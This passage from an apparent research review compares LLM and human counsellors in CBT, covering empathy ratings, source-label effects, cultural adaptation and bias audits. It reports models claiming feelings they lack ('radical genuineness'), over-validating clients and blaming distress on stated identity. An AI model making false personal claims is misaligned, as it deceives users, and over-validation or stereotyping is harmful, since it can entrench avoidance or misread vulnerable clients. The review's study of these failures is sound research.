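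The model was Llama 3.1 70B, which the team ran on its own hardware, as a clinic might to keep patient data private. Its prompt contained a summary of the programme, the patient's basic details and the message, but no sample replies. The researchers used its first answer each time, whatever the quality. They asked both the psychologists and the model for 800 to 1,200 characters, but the median reply was 1,587 characters for the psychologists and 1,674 for Llama.

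Fifty-four clinicians, two-thirds of them psychologists and the rest medical doctors, then rated ten replies without knowing the source. Each of five messages had one reply from a human and one from Llama.

| Quality, rated 1 to 5 | Llama 3.1 | Psychologists | Difference | Size of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 | +0.04 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 | −0.08 | 0.13 |
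| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 | +0.22 | 0.42 |
| Professionalism | 4.25 | 4.11 | +0.14 | 0.24 |
| Adherence to the programme | 4.13 | 4.13 | +0.01 | 0.03 |

Empathy is the only quality with a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001), but Lamm and colleagues consider that difference too small to be meaningful. The *d* of 0.42 looks moderate because the clinicians' average ratings varied little, but the gap is less than a quarter of one step on the scale.

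Because the ratings cover replies to only five messages, they describe these ten replies well but are weaker evidence of how Llama or the psychologists would answer other patients. Translation could also have changed the tone of the human replies, but not of Llama's, which were written in English.

### Why the comments were harsher than the scores

Thirty of the clinicians also wrote comments. They described Llama's replies as well written and structured, often with meaningful advice, but also as generic, impersonal and detached from the message. Some found the empathy excessive and thought the advice might reinforce avoidance because it wasn't challenging enough. The clinicians found the human replies wordier and less organised, but more concrete and personal, with a better balance between sympathy and a push to change.

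In CBT this could matter far more than a difference of a fifth of a point in empathy scores. Suppose Samir wrote that he still parks on the street and is ashamed of it. A kind reply might tell him to be gentle with himself and go back when he feels ready, but that could keep him out of the car park for months. A clumsier reply would probably help him more if it suggested that he sit in the parked car for five minutes on Thursday and write down beforehand what he expects to happen.

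Lamm and colleagues offer two reasons why the scores don't reflect these complaints. A single question for each quality may be too coarse, and clinicians may have been more likely to comment when they had a reservation. The clinicians who commented gave much the same scores as the whole group, so they weren't simply harsher raters. But they commented on only a little over half the replies they read, and could have skipped the ones they liked.

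The wording of the questions probably contributed too. Clinicians rated how far they agreed that "The response is empathetic", so a reply with too much empathy could still get the highest score. They were not asked whether the reply challenged the patient. A lack of challenge should lower the helpfulness score, and helpfulness was the only quality on which the psychologists scored higher, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

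Generic writing is also hard to detect until a rater has seen several replies, and a tidy but impersonal reply can earn the same overall mark as a personal but rambling one. The scores and comments are therefore compatible. The clinicians thought both kinds of reply were good, for different reasons, and had different worries about them.

### Trainees writing by hand

*Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues, 2025) found a much wider gap in empathy. Behavioural activation is a CBT method that helps depressed people return to rewarding activities. Eight German psychotherapists in training and six LLMs responded to ten therapy scenarios, such as a patient crying after failing to complete a difficult task. They predicted what the patient was thinking and feeling, outlined how they would continue, and wrote a reply. The models,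 all from spring 2024 or earlier, were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini Pro 1.5, Claude Opus, Llama 3 70B and Command R+.

Two licensed psychotherapists scored the answers without knowing their source. The trainees averaged 3.14 out of 5 for empathy, and the models averaged 4.33. Across the 48 possible pairings of a trainee with a model, the trainee scored higher in the equivalent of only two. The difference still narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

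The trainees then attended a five-hour workshop and had five weeks to study the materials before taking the test again. Their empathy score rose to 3.64, while the models, which now had the same materials in their prompts, stayed at about the same level, 4.35. The difference between the two groups on this second test was significant. The trainees also improved in how closely they followed therapeutic principles and techniques, from 2.79 to 3.54, which put them above the models' first score of 3.31. With the materials, the models reached 3.96. Napiwotzki and colleagues acknowledge that the models, unlike the trainees, had the materials available during the test.

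The trainees also had only 90 minutes for 20 multiple-choice questions and 30 written answers, which left at most three minutes per written answer, and they wrote by hand. Napiwotzki and colleagues suspect that this made the human answers shorter and affected the ratings. The Danish psychologists had six times as long per reply, far more experience and a keyboard, and they trailed by 0.22 points, compared with 1.19 for the trainees. The two studies used different models and questions, but much of the trainees' deficit may be due to these conditions.

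Models also got credit for a kind of deceptive empathy. One of the validation strategies the raters looked for was "radical genuineness", meaning a personal reflection such as "I would have felt the same", which would be untrue coming from a program. In the first test they recorded it 14 times across the six models and eight times across the eight trainees, but the difference wasn't significant.

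### When raters know or suspect the source

None of these blind ratings match the situation of people who use a chatbot, since they normally know what they are talking to. Hatch and colleagues asked their panel to guess who had written each reply. The guesses were barely better than chance, at 56% correct for the therapists' replies and 51% for GPT-4's, but they went with large differences in the ratings:

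| Actual writer | Rater believed a therapist wrote it | Rater believed ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 28.8 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 30.0 | 25.5 |

On average, replies that people attributed to a therapist scored 5.7 points higher, more than three times the difference between the actual writers' scores. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the ratings, because people who find a reply cold may then decide that a machine wrote it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a 2025 study, clinicians guessed the source of psychological advice at about chance level and also gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written.

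To test whether the stated source of a reply changes how people rate it, researchers have to assign the source label themselves. Rubin and colleagues (2025) did this in nine studies with 6,282 participants, reported in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*. Every reply came from an AI, but participants rated replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. The effect held across different reply lengths, delays and models. Rubin and colleagues attribute it mainly to replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Participants also felt less empathy from a supposedly human reply when they suspected that AI had helped write it.

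The effect of a label can be fairly small. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice, and those who believed it came from a human found it more empathic than those who believed it came from AI (*d* = 0.27). Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI was rated no better than advice labelled as AI alone, which is a problem for the use Lamm and colleagues have in mind, where a therapist edits a model's draft. Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* describes a survey of 201 adults who significantly preferred therapy communication without AI assistance.

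*AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain had 84 graduate students of clinical psychology rate three excerpts from human therapy sessions and three from a customised version of ChatGPT 4, matched for length, topic and complexity. When the students didn't know the source, they rated the AI excerpts higher for empathy, professionalism and correctness. When the researchers then swapped the labels, the students preferred the excerpts they believed were human. Once they learned the true sources, they rated the human excerpts higher on all three qualities.

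Dolan gives no effect sizes, but an earlier study from the same group does. In *Revealing the source*, Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024) asked 140 people to rate ChatGPT's and clinical psychology students' replies to everyday problems. Participants didn't know that AI was involved and preferred ChatGPT's replies. Six months later, 111 of them rated the same replies with the sources named. Ratings of the human replies rose by a *d* of 0.42 to 0.57, while ratings of ChatGPT's replies hardly changed. Empathy wasn't one of the three qualities they rated, but the human replies now scored higher than ChatGPT's on authenticity.

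Aversion to AI alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because participants had initially assumed that people wrote all the replies, so the labels didn't change what they believed about the source of the human ones. They may have valued the human replies more the second time because they could now compare them with replies they knew came from AI. The six months between ratings could also have played a part, since the study had no group that rated the replies twice without labels.

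Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 people, who rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of selected human writers even when they knew which replies were the AI's. They also rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders.

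These results can be consistent if labelling the source lowers the AI's score, but not always enough to put the human ahead. The outcome would then depend largely on how good the human replies were and who was judging. Pareek and Jain's raters were trainee therapists who had just learned that the researchers had misled them about which excerpts a machine had written. Both facts may have made them more inclined to favour the humans.

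### Choosing a person over a better-rated reply

People may also want something from a reply that ratings of its wording don't measure. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI would respond to a situation, then received and rated a real reply from the source they had picked. The AI was GPT-4o, and none of the human writers were therapists.

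| Study | Participants | Human writers | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings, in points on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults online | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (combined score) |
| 2 | 196 students | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 (empathy) |
| 3 | 195 students | Writers selected for quality, and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 (empathy) |
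| 4 | 148 adults online | Online strangers | 58.4% | 0.26 (empathy) |

In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in scenarios, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. In the fourth, they described their own experiences, which the replies addressed. Participants consistently chose the human more often, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

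Participants mildly preferred humans, but still picked the AI about four times in ten, and around a quarter of those in the first and fourth studies picked it most of the time. The AI's lead in the ratings also shrank by almost four-fifths from the second study to the third, when the human replies came from people selected for writing well or trained to support others. Any finding that AI is "more empathic than humans" therefore depends partly on which humans the researchers recruited. The ratings are also weakened because participants rated only replies from a source they had chosen, and may have chosen the AI in situations where they expected it to do well.

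Wenger and colleagues also asked participants how much effort seemed to have gone into each reply. The psychologist Anat Perry has argued that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort to give, and so shows the receiver that they matter. Participants found replies more empathic when they seemed to take more effort, and in the second and third studies this link was stronger for human replies. But participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have been judging how much work the reply would have taken a person.

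In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) about the research, Cameron suggests that people might accept less skilful empathy from someone who knows them well. Wenger points out that even the crisis responders had no relationship with the people they wrote to. A therapist in the tenth week of treatment has a relationship with the client, so these studies may understate how much clients would prefer their own therapist. They are more informative about a choice between a chatbot and a volunteer the client has never met.

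### Length, tone and polish

Models may earn higher blind ratings simply because they write more. In the couple-therapy study, GPT-4's replies were 1.9 times as long as the therapists'. Hatch and colleagues also used software to classify how empathic each reply was, and GPT-4 scored higher than the therapists (*d* = 0.75). After they adjusted for length and for the number of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, the difference fell to 0.25. Length and word choice may therefore explain most of the advantage, but the adjusted figure is weak evidence because there were only 36 replies and the plausible values ranged from −0.73 to 1.18.

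Length can't fully explain the AI's advantage, because Llama scored slightly higher on empathy than the psychologists with replies only about 5% longer. Pareek and Jain matched their excerpts for length, and the AI still did better when the students didn't know the source. Longer replies may widen a small gap, though, perhaps because readers take length as a sign of effort.

Tone is another possible explanation. GPT-4's replies contained more positive sentiment than the therapists' (*d* = 0.92) and less negative sentiment (*d* = −1.04). Positive language is pleasant to read, and members of the public who see one reply have little reason to mark it down. CBT therapists have more reason to do so, because steady reassurance can become over-validation. The comments in the Danish study about excessive empathy suggest that at least some experienced clinicians notice this.

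The effect of polish is harder to assess because none of these studies varied it separately. Pareek and Jain think their AI excerpts did well because smooth, predictable phrasing resembles reflective listening. In the Danish study, clinicians often took uneven or informal writing as a sign of a human author, and correctly identified 79% of the human replies but only 63% of Llama's. Such writing didn't seem to make the human replies less useful to them. Researchers could test polish directly by having a model tidy the grammar and layout of therapists' replies without changing the content, and checking whether the empathy ratings rise.

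### From one reply to a whole session

The features that seem to help a model in a single reply, such as warmth, may count against it over a whole session, at least with experienced raters. In *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy*, a preprint covering 103 simulated CBT sessions, AI therapists used more words than human ones, took fewer turns, were more positive and matched the client's mood and meaning more closely. Only raters with more experience of therapy could reliably tell which sessions an AI had led, and they disliked its style.

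In *Human-Human vs Human-AI Therapy*, 63 therapists read transcripts of clients talking to a therapist or to Pi, a chatbot. They identified the source correctly only 53.9% of the time and rated Pi's transcripts higher on average.

Raters who see only a single reply also give the counsellor little credit for a question that becomes useful later, such as asking Samir who "they" are, and can't see how the counsellor would respond to a correction. Lamm and colleagues call their use of single exchanges a particularly important limitation, because LLMs tend to perform much worse as a conversation goes on.

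Cultural responsiveness is especially hard to judge from one reply. Hatch and colleagues included an item on whether the reply was relevant for different backgrounds and cultures. A reply general enough to suit almost anyone could score well on that item, but Samir needs one that addresses what providing for a family means to him.

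## Tests of cultural fit

Researchers can test whether treatment materials suit a cultural group, or whether a counsellor responds well to one client's culture. Materials are much easier to test, because a researcher needs only a finished text and some people from the group to rate it. Testing a counsellor requires a conversation and, ideally, a client who can report what it was like.

### Who rates what

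Four instruments cover parts of this, and they differ mainly in whose opinion they record.

| Instrument | Who rates | What they rate | Use on LLM-led CBT sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological Validity Model | Nobody; developers use it as a checklist | Eight dimensions of a treatment | None as a rating; developers have used it to adapt texts and a chatbot |
| Cultural Relevance Questionnaire | People from the cultural group | How well a programme or text fits the group | Only on AI-adapted texts |
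| Cultural Humility Scale | The client | The therapist's openness and lack of superiority | Apparently none |
| Cross-Cultural Counseling Inventory, revised version | An observer, often a supervisor | The counsellor's skill with clients from other cultures | Apparently none |

Guillermo Bernal and colleagues published the Ecological Validity Model in 1995 as a framework for adapting treatments to Hispanic clients. Its eight dimensions are language, persons, metaphors, content, concepts, goals, methods and context. For Samir, "persons" would include who treats him and how the two of them relate, and "goals" would include whether the treatment aims at something his family would recognise as recovery. A developer can adapt a treatment along all eight dimensions and still not know whether the adaptation succeeded.

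The Cultural Relevance Questionnaire is one test of cultural fit. In its section on a programme as a whole, people rate five statements from 1 to 5. Three cover whether the programme's behaviour, setting and goals are familiar, one covers its concepts and symbols, and one covers its dialect and slang.

Clients use the Cultural Humility Scale to rate their own therapist, for example on whether the therapist asks when uncertain or makes assumptions about them. A therapist who knew little about a client's background could still score well by asking. The Cross-Cultural Counseling Inventory gives more credit for knowledge, and an observer judges whether the therapist used that knowledge well.

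The client's opinion of cultural fit seems to matter most. In a 2018 meta-analysis by Alberto Soto and colleagues, clients' ratings of their therapist's cultural competence correlated moderately with treatment outcomes, while therapists' ratings of themselves hardly correlated with outcomes. Yet the main comparisons of human-led and LLM-led CBT sessions relied on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which has no item for culture.

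Raters' backgrounds may also affect the scores they give. In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), a study of models' replies in conversations about post-traumatic stress, non-White participants gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average empathy score of 3.81, and White participants gave it 3.53. Scores for the other models followed a similar pattern, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

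### An experiment with Arabic speakers

Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026), in *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, compared CBT texts adapted by an AI with texts adapted by a psychologist. The AI and the psychologist each translated two exercises from Swedish internet CBT programmes into Arabic, one on exposure and one on noticing automatic thoughts. Both had the same instructions, based on the eight dimensions of the Ecological Validity Model, except that the researchers told the AI to act as a licensed psychologist.

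The human psychologist had a Syrian background, lived in Sweden and had adapted internet CBT before. He needed four and a half hours. The article doesn't name the AI model, so the result is hard to apply to any particular system.

The raters were 128 Arabic-speaking refugees, immigrants and children of immigrants, nearly all living in Sweden, Denmark or Germany. Each rated two texts without knowing who or what had produced them. The table gives average scores on the Cultural Relevance Questionnaire, which run from 5 to 25.

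| | AI | Psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, exposure | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| First rating, automatic thoughts | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| Second rating, exposure | 18.8 | 17.4 |
| Second rating, automatic thoughts | 17.6 | 18.4 |

In the first rating, people found the AI's texts significantly more culturally relevant than the psychologist's (P = .02). The source of the text accounted for about 4.5% of the variation in scores (η² = 0.045). The AI's texts scored about 2.1 points higher, but this difference may be overstated, because the subscale averages for the psychologist's text on automatic thoughts add up to about 18, not the reported total of 16.8. Calculating all the totals from the subscales would reduce the difference to about 1.5 points.

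The difference almost disappeared in the second rating (P = .72). The AI's average hardly changed, while the psychologist's rose by about a point and a half. By then the raters had another text for comparison, which may have made them rate the psychologist's text more generously. Language had little to do with the AI's early lead, since raters saw no clear difference in how well the dialect and idiom suited them (P = .34).

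Raters also answered eight questions on acceptability, such as whether they liked the exercise and how much effort it took to read. The AI's texts averaged about 3.5 out of 5 in the first rating and the psychologist's about 3.3, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .09). In the second rating, both averaged about 3.4 (P = .95). Answers to the eight questions were not very consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha = 0.60), so a small real difference would have been hard to detect.

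Demetry and colleagues conclude that people may find AI-adapted materials about as culturally relevant as a psychologist's. The two ratings support this conclusion better than a claim that the AI did better. The comparison involved only one psychologist, and another might have done better or worse. The raters were not patients, and about three-quarters had a university degree. The researchers also excluded 453 of the 581 people who finished, because they were not Arabic-speaking immigrants or refugees or because they took less than ten minutes.

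Even so, the result is encouraging for a clinic that has no Arabic-speaking psychologist free for half a day. An AI could draft an exercise, and someone who knows the community could correct it.

### Why a good text isn't enough

A text is written before the client says anything, so it can't respond to what the client says. If Arabic were Samir's language, he could read an excellent Arabic exercise on exposure, and still nobody would ask him why his father's attendance record bothers him.

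One way to use adapted text in a conversation is to write most of the replies in advance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for Psy-Bot, a seven-day programme for Chinese university students, in *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness*. They worked through Bernal's eight dimensions with three experts on mental health in China and ten students. The chatbot used Chinese idioms, discussed emotion indirectly and addressed the fear that seeking help means losing face. Before the trial, three experts rated its cultural relevance at an average of 4.1 out of 5.

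The researchers then randomly assigned 100 students to use Psy-Bot or join a waiting list. Depression (*d* = 0.71) and loneliness (*d* = 0.60) fell more among the users, but anxiety did not. Since no group used an unadapted version, the trial can't show whether the cultural adaptation contributed to these results. The outcome measures also left out the students' own view of Psy-Bot's cultural fit.

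The trial is also weak evidence about LLMs, because only 10% of Psy-Bot's replies were generated to suit the context. Of the rest, 70% were fixed scripts and 20% were filled-in templates. Scripts are a sensible way to avoid cultural blunders, but they cover only the remarks the developers expected.

Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026), in *An Ubuntu-guided large language model framework for cognitive behavioral mental health dialogue*, had an LLM write the replies. Ubuntu is an African philosophy in which a person's well-being depends on relationships with family, community and the divine. The researchers took 5,711 exchanges from an existing set of artificial CBT conversations and had an older GPT model rewrite the counsellor's side. The rewriting added Ubuntu values, Bible verses and African proverbs, simplified the English, and removed clinical terms. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini,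 a small model from 2024, on the result and named it Karabo.

They assessed Karabo's cultural expression on seven criteria:

- simple language
- familiar names and respectful titles
- culturally meaningful metaphors
- spiritual references that suit the context
- no stigmatising clinical terms
- familiar bodily descriptions of distress, such as a heavy chest
- a therapeutic goal for the conversation

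Three South African psychologists, each with at least ten years' experience, reviewed samples of the training data. They gave an average of 3.82 out of 5 for the changes that added Ubuntu and plainer language, 3.86 for the proverbs and 2.36 for the scripture. These scores apply to the rewritten examples Karabo learned from, not to its conversations.

The researchers tested Karabo on nine cases they had invented with a psychologist, not on real clients. The first client, whose position is much like Samir's, is the eldest child, has just left school and is already the family's main breadwinner. Prayer used to help, but now the client says, "I feel like God doesn't hear me anymore."

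Karabo never mentions the prayer. Four replies in a row suggest talking to someone. When the client fears the family would be ashamed, Karabo doesn't ask what they would find shameful. The client calls it a blessing to provide but wants "to live a bit", which is close to the conflict a CBT therapist would want to explore, and Karabo recommends finding a balance. Its replies are simple, kind and free of clinical terms, so they meet several of the seven criteria.

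Karabo did better when clients proposed something religious, encouraging one who wanted to read the Bible and leading another in a short prayer. But in the eighth case, it told a client who feared being cast out by the family that it was important to do things "that make you happy and feel good", whatever others might want. This advice is close to the individualism the researchers were trying to avoid. Forane and colleagues suggest that Karabo could have said the family values the client even if they don't always express it. But a counsellor cannot know that, and would do better to ask why the client expects to be cast out.

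An automatic scoring program rated most of these conversations highly for naturalness and coherence, including the first and the eighth. In the second, the client complained, "Didn't you just ask this question?" The next reply still scored about 0.97 out of 1 for coherence. Such scores show that Karabo writes fluently, but they would not reveal most failures of responsiveness.

Karabo is a small model, and a stronger one might repeat itself less. But Demetry and colleagues summarise an earlier test in which Aleem, Zahoor and Naseem found a similar problem with ChatGPT. Aleem's team told ChatGPT to act as a multicultural therapist and gave it scenarios with cultural details to notice. ChatGPT drifted back to its usual manner, validated what the user said without much understanding, and gave superficial advice.

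*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classifies such failures in a framework of 15 ethical violations, based on professional codes of conduct and grouped under five themes. One theme is a lack of contextual understanding, in which the counsellor ignores the client's lived experience and gives advice that is oversimplified, irrelevant or the same for everyone. Another, unfair discrimination, includes cultural and religious bias.

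The framework draws on the same LLM sessions as the group's comparison with peer counsellors, so the father whose 40-day custom GPT-4 never asked about is the same case in both. Because the framework covers only LLM sessions, it doesn't show whether humans commit these violations less often. It is useful for measurement because it separates ignoring a client's background from treating the client worse because of it, and a developer can reduce one while increasing the other.

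Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on ethical boundaries in mental health support in China. In 100 scenarios about fairness, respect, autonomy and well-being, 26% of the models' first replies broke a standard. When the first reply was acceptable, a later one broke a standard 59% of the time. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed more than half of these failures. Not all of the failures were cultural.

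### Changing only the client's identity

Researchers can also audit a model to test whether it treats clients differently because of who they are. They send it versions of a message that differ only in the client's stated identity, then compare the replies.

In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 11 Reddit posts that gave no clue to the writer's background. They added details suggesting that the writer was a Black or White man or woman, either explicitly ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or through hints such as a mention of natural hair. Classifiers scored the replies for the three kinds of empathy in EPITOME. For the altered posts, GPT-4's average score ranged from 0.47 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.53 for the unaltered posts. Scores for replies from online workers varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54.

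The results were less reassuring for unaltered posts. The researchers had GPT-4 guess each writer's race and compared its replies across the groups. Its replies to writers it guessed were Black were 2% to 15% less empathic than its replies to White writers or writers of unknown race, depending on the prompt (the upper figure is 13% in the abstract). Its replies to writers it guessed were Asian were 5% to 17% less empathic.

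The two results are compatible. Adding one detail to a post isolates the effect of that detail, but it leaves out most of the ways people's writing differs. Real posts include those differences, along with differences in subject and severity that are unrelated to bias. GPT-4 may have responded to race, to dialect, or to the problems people described. The groups were also uneven, with 253 posts by writers GPT-4 classified as Black and 47 by writers it classified as White.

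In a newer audit, *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) covered more cultures. They gave 300 accounts of emotional experiences to Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and combined ages, genders and cultural regions into 315 descriptions of the user. All four models showed less empathy to users described as being from a Confucian culture, a group that includes China and Japan, than to users with any other attribute.

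Many of the shifts were small, and they often shrank or reversed when a description combined several attributes. For example, describing the user as over 55 lowered Llama's score for exploring the user's feelings by 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 2 when age was the only detail, but barely lowered it when the description also included gender and culture. An audit that changes one attribute at a time may therefore exaggerate the effect on real clients, who have all of these attributes.

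A lower EPITOME score doesn't always mean worse treatment, because EPITOME gives more credit for openly expressed warmth and some people prefer a restrained reply. Malik and colleagues can show that the models respond differently when given a cultural label, but only users from those cultures could tell us whether they welcome the difference.

### When attention to culture becomes a stereotype

*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent audit, examined how models explain a client's distress. It added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White" to the start of 654 Reddit posts from people with suicidal thoughts and 500 posts about self-harm from another collection. Six models replied to every version, and another LLM judged whether each reply blamed the distress on the identity when the post had not.

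The rates at which each model recognised suicide risk and offered crisis resources differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. The models' explanations did vary with identity, most of all in two of the models. The table shows how often those two models' replies blamed the person's identity.

| Model and posts | Marginalised identities | Majority identities | Immigrants |
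|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, suicidal thoughts | 4.6% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, self-harm | 8.7% | 0.3% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, suicidal thoughts | 4.8% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, self-harm | 8.9% | 0.2% | 20% |

Three of the other models showed a smaller gap in the same direction, and Phi-4-mini almost never blamed the identity. Gemini and Qwen are among the newer models in the audit, so releasing better models doesn't seem to have fixed the problem.

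Goel and colleagues use the term "compassionate othering" for treating someone kindly but mainly as a member of a group that suffers. In one example, a person had written about surgery, rent and a relationship. The reply mentioned "financial worries" when the post began "I'm White", but in the same place mentioned "your immigration status" when it began "I'm an immigrant". In another example, the reply to a writer presented as bisexual turned shame about emotions into shame about bisexuality.

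Immigrants were the most likely to have their distress blamed on their identity, yet fewer than 3% of replies to them offered a resource for immigrants. LGBTQ+ writers got a specific resource in 15% to 28% of replies.

The same thing could happen to Samir. A model given only his name, or instructed to consider his culture, might reply that men from his background often feel pressure to provide. He might feel understood, but if he doesn't share that expectation, he would have to correct the reply before the session could continue.

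Ordinary empathy ratings can reward unsupported assumptions about a client. Under EPITOME, a statement about what the client is going through counts as an interpretation and raises the score, whether or not the client has given any reason to believe it. Goel and colleagues point out that a rise in measured empathy towards minorities could therefore partly reflect stereotyping.

The audit has limits. An unsupported explanation may still be true, since discrimination does cause distress. The researchers also didn't ask users how the replies came across. People rarely announce an identity in one bare sentence at the start of a message, so a model may reasonably infer from such a sentence that the identity matters. The LLM judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with one of the researchers on 49 of 50 replies about whether the reply attributed the user's problem to the identity.

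Unlike some audits, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no differences by race or sex that survived statistical correction when four open-weight models answered questions about six invented cases. But the models gave short, structured answers, which leave little room to explain a patient's suffering.

Developers have tried opposite instructions to solve the problem. Gabriel and colleagues told GPT-4 to use information about race, gender and age, and the significant gaps in empathy disappeared, though results for two other models were mixed. Goel and colleagues used a prompt, written with a clinician, that told models how to acknowledge what people disclose, assess their safety and direct them to support. The prompt cut the share of replies that blamed the identity to under 1%, but the models also said less about identity in general, which would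 be a loss for a client whose distress comes from racism.

Forane and colleagues took the first approach much further with the Ubuntu system. Because most South Africans are Christian, they told Karabo that it could assume the user was Christian if appropriate. For the training data, they used a model to identify where scripture would help, then added it at random, with a 70% chance each time. One of the reviewing psychologists objected to including religious comments in psychological practice. Forane and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to Western secular norms, and they are right that faith is central to many clients' lives. But a Muslim client in Johannesburg would also have good reason to object, and the researchers recommend letting users choose whether they want religious guidance.

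A counsellor who asks clients about their culture can usually avoid both ignoring it and stereotyping them. Goel and colleagues cite the Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of questions that clinicians use to learn how clients explain their own difficulties. For Samir, one question might be enough: "Is providing for everyone something you believe in yourself, or something other people expect of you?"

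### How human counsellors do

Human helpers make similar mistakes. In Gabriel and colleagues' data, Reddit users' replies were about 11% less empathic to people GPT-4 classified as Black, and about 13% less empathic to those it classified as Asian, than to those it classified as White. These gaps are close to those in GPT-4's own replies, though they could partly reflect what the posts were about. The term "compassionate othering" comes from research on medical students, who described a refugee patient with real concern but mainly in terms of the hardship they presumed the patient had faced.

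Trained therapists also offend clients. In a 2014 study by Jesse Owen and colleagues, about half of the clients from racial and ethnic minorities at a university counselling centre reported at least one microaggression, or subtle slight, from their therapist. About three-quarters of those clients said they never discussed it with the therapist. An LLM that misjudges a client's culture therefore misses a standard that therapists do not reliably meet either.

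The peer counsellors' best sessions, in which clients discussed family customs and religion, were still better than any LLM conversation in these studies. But those sessions were selected because they went well, while the audits measure average performance. Nobody seems to have rated human and LLM counsellors on the same cultural scale after live sessions with similar clients. The Cultural Humility Scale would suit such a comparison because clients can report whether a counsellor made assumptions about them without having to decide whether an LLM can be humble.

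## Clients' own ratings and symptom outcomes

A gap that only observers notice may not matter to someone like Samir, who wants to feel understood and to use the car park at work again. Researchers can ask clients how a session went and measure their symptoms before and after treatment. These two measures don't always agree with each other or with observers' scores.

### How closely ratings go with recovery

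Research on human therapists gives a rough idea of how much a gap in empathy should matter. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) pooled 59 samples with 3,599 clients and found a correlation of 0.31 between therapist empathy and therapy outcome. Their update, *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (2018), found a correlation of about 0.28. Flückiger's meta-analysis found about the same correlation between the working alliance and outcome. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010) found a correlation of only 0.07 between therapists' rated competence and outcome, which was not significantly different from zero.

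| Quality of the therapist or relationship | Correlation with outcome | Share of the variation in outcome | Clients who improve, high scorers against low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.28 | 8% | 64% against 36% |
| Working alliance | 0.28 | 8% | 64% against 36% |
| Rated competence | 0.07 | 0.5% | 53.5% against 46.5% |

The third column is the square of the correlation. The last column splits clients into two equal groups by whether their therapist scored high or low, and assumes that half of all clients improve.

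A correlation can also be converted into points on a symptom questionnaire. The PHQ-9, a nine-question measure of depression, runs from 0 to 27, and changes in clients' scores often have a standard deviation of about six points. With that spread, a therapist one standard deviation more empathic than average would be associated with about 1.7 points more improvement, and a therapist one standard deviation more competent than average with about 0.4 points more. These figures come from correlations among human therapists, so they don't show that empathy caused the improvement, and nobody has shown that they hold for LLM counsellors.

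The correlation for competence may be too low. Disagreement between raters weakens it, but correcting for the median ICC of 0.65 raises it only to about 0.09. A bigger problem may be that trials usually select and train their therapists, so they include too few incompetent ones to measure how incompetence affects clients. Webb and colleagues also found a stronger relation in studies of depression, for which Young and Beck designed the CTRS. Still, a gap of two or three CTRS points between a human and a program is very weak evidence about whose clients will recover.

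*Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success*, a study of hospital patients, cites two meta-analyses in which patients' ratings of empathy predicted success better than therapists' or observers' ratings did. Part of this advantage may arise because the same patient often fills in both the empathy and symptom questionnaires, and a hopeful mood would improve the scores on both.

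Therapists can misjudge how empathic they seem to clients. In the role-plays in *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*, therapists rated their own empathy higher when they focused on emotions than when they focused on solutions (58.4 against 56.3 on a Barrett-Lennard scale), but clients rated it about the same (58.4 and 58.2).

### What clients say after an empathic reply

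A client's next turn is a more immediate sign of whether empathy has had an effect. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,573 transcribed sessions between human therapists and 37 clients. Language models scored each therapist turn for empathy and exploratory questions, and scored the client's next turn for how personal it was and what emotions it expressed.

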